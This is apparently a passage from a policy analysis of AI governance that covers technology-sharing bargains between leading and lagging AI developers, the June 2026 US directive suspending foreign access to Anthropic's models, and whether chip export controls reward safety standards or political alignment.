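A leader can also offer a rival a new benefit in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard in exchange for the laggard giving up the most dangerous kind of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power if they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

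Whether the leader and the laggard can agree depends on the gap between them. In a simplified example, the leader can offer one package of technology that is worth 40 to the laggard but leaves the leader 20 worse off. If the laggard races instead, it gets 10 in everyday benefits plus some chance of a prize worth 100. The leader then loses 5 from extra accidents and has the same chance of losing the prize.

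| Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of the race to the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 15 | Leader offers nothing, so both race |
| 20% | 30 | 25 | Leader shares and laggard holds back |
| 40% | 50 | 45 | Laggard refuses the offer, so both race |

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of leading are high, the leader and the laggard can sometimes make a deal only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to give anything away, while one that is close would rather try to win. But if everyday advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without a deal.

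Regular cash payments would not work as well, because the leader would keep pulling ahead while the laggard stood still. If the laggard's chance of winning fell from, say, 20 to 10 per cent, the leader would stop paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would never agree. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. According to Stafford and Trager, such deals can survive even when neither side can perfectly check what the other is doing.

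The nuclear bargain has a good record. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, although protection by nuclear-armed allies was another reason for restraint. Some researchers believe that help with civilian nuclear programs also spread knowledge useful for weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would carry a similar risk, since some of them also make models more capable.

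It is unclear whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size. An American lead of six to twelve months might be small enough that China would prefer to race. Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation without promising anything in return, which makes an official offer less valuable. In the model, restraint means giving up a line of research, which a rival may notice more easily than careless testing. The United States would have to watch Chinese laboratories closely enough to know whether sharing its technology had made them more careful.

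### The June 2026 export directive

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could withhold AI models from other countries. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, because other public models could find the same software flaws without being jailbroken.

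Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not apply the ban selectively on a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Excluding foreigners was therefore fast, but it also hurt the country that imposed the ban. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that more than 170 technology executives objected that the ban took strong tools away from people defending computer systems. A club could reduce this harm by checking customers' nationality in advance, but no such system was ready in June.

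Allies wanted to regain access to the models. At the G7 summit in France that week, Britain asked for an exemption and the American government refused. The Jerusalem Post reported that some governments, in talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, proposed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron discussed the idea with G7 leaders and technology executives, including Amodei and Altman (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). These requests are good evidence that governments value access to the best models, but not that the benefits of access would outweigh the drawbacks of strict rules for them.

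On 26 June the American government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

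These controls excluded countries but did not create a club, because no country could regain access by changing its rules. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet Britain could not get an exemption. The European Union, which had strict rules for frontier models, secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Neither had to do anything about safety for the controls to end.

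A real club would also have aimed its penalty at countries with lax developers. The June directive burdened an American developer and its customers, most of them in countries with no frontier developer to regulate. China had little to lose because Anthropic was not offering its models there before the directive.

### Do chip controls reward safety or loyalty?

Excluding a country gives it a reason to be strict only if becoming strict would end the exclusion. Suppose advanced chips are worth 3 to C. If C's rules don't affect whether it can buy them, it stays lax even when it is excluded, because strict rules would still leave it 2 worse off.

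American chip controls are mostly unconditional in this sense. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the November 2026 rule on rented chips is meant to close a gap in existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips could end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption for those five countries.

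These conditions depend on who owns a company and where its chips may go, not on how carefully it tests its models. A Malaysian company with excellent sandboxes would still need a licence that a careless American company in Malaysia might not need. Belfield attributes other countries' support for earlier chip controls to their shared worries about China and their alliances with the United States.

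Even allies that cooperate with the United States can't be sure of keeping access to its AI models. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI, in late June, while the ban on Mythos and Fable was still in force. When the ban ended, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The American government was also objecting to Europe's AI rules, so European strictness may have counted against the EU. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it baffling that Washington was willing to loosen chip controls for China while cutting off allies from Anthropic's models.

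Chip controls can make the world safer without rewarding anyone, because a developer's carelessness matters less if it can't get enough chips to build a dangerous model. But holding China back this way gives its government no reason to make its developers more careful. Belfield's proposal would, by letting China buy advanced chips once inspectors confirmed that it met the same standards as everyone else. The offer can only change China's rules if the club is willing to admit China. American officials who mainly want to stay ahead would dislike that, since a China with strict rules and the best chips would be a stronger competitor.

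Belfield also expects objections from Gulf states that buy many chips but lack frontier regulation, which might resent having to qualify, and from poorer countries, which could see the arrangement as another division between those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. An open standard that any country could meet would answer part of this complaint. The American approach to models was further from such a standard in October 2026, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government had not published its framework for them. It was unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

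### Does exclusion speed up rival supply chains?

A rival supplier can break up a club even with an inferior product. If C can use the rival to replace 40 per cent of the value of what A and B withhold, its loss falls from 3 to 1.8. That is less than the 2 it gains by staying lax, so it leaves.

The June ban encouraged countries to look for replacements. Macron said that Europeans would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Clemens Fuest, the president of Germany's ifo Institute, estimated that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure and called for more data centres, chip factories and energy supplies there. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

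The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, though they were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. It is hard to know how much of the later investment would have happened anyway, since the ban lasted less than three weeks and many governments already wanted to depend less on American companies.

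Chips are harder to replace than models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making equivalent chips despite heavy investment, and that smuggling was relatively small. That gives a chip club some time, but each new restriction makes a domestic chip industry more attractive to any government that fears being restricted next. Chatham House doubts that tighter controls on chips or models can fully prevent their spread.

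Clear conditions would weaken the motive to find other suppliers. A government that knew which safety rules would guarantee its supply could adopt them instead of paying for its own chip factories. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help design the controls so that all apply similar standards. The United States would have to give up some freedom to withdraw access for other reasons, such as a trade dispute.

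A club would be much stronger if both the United States and China belonged to it. They could then require strict rules from any third country that wanted its own frontier developer, and if one withheld chips or models, that country could not get them from the other. This would help keep new entrants from undermining a treaty between the two powers. It would not persuade either power to accept strict rules itself, because each already has most of what the club could offer.
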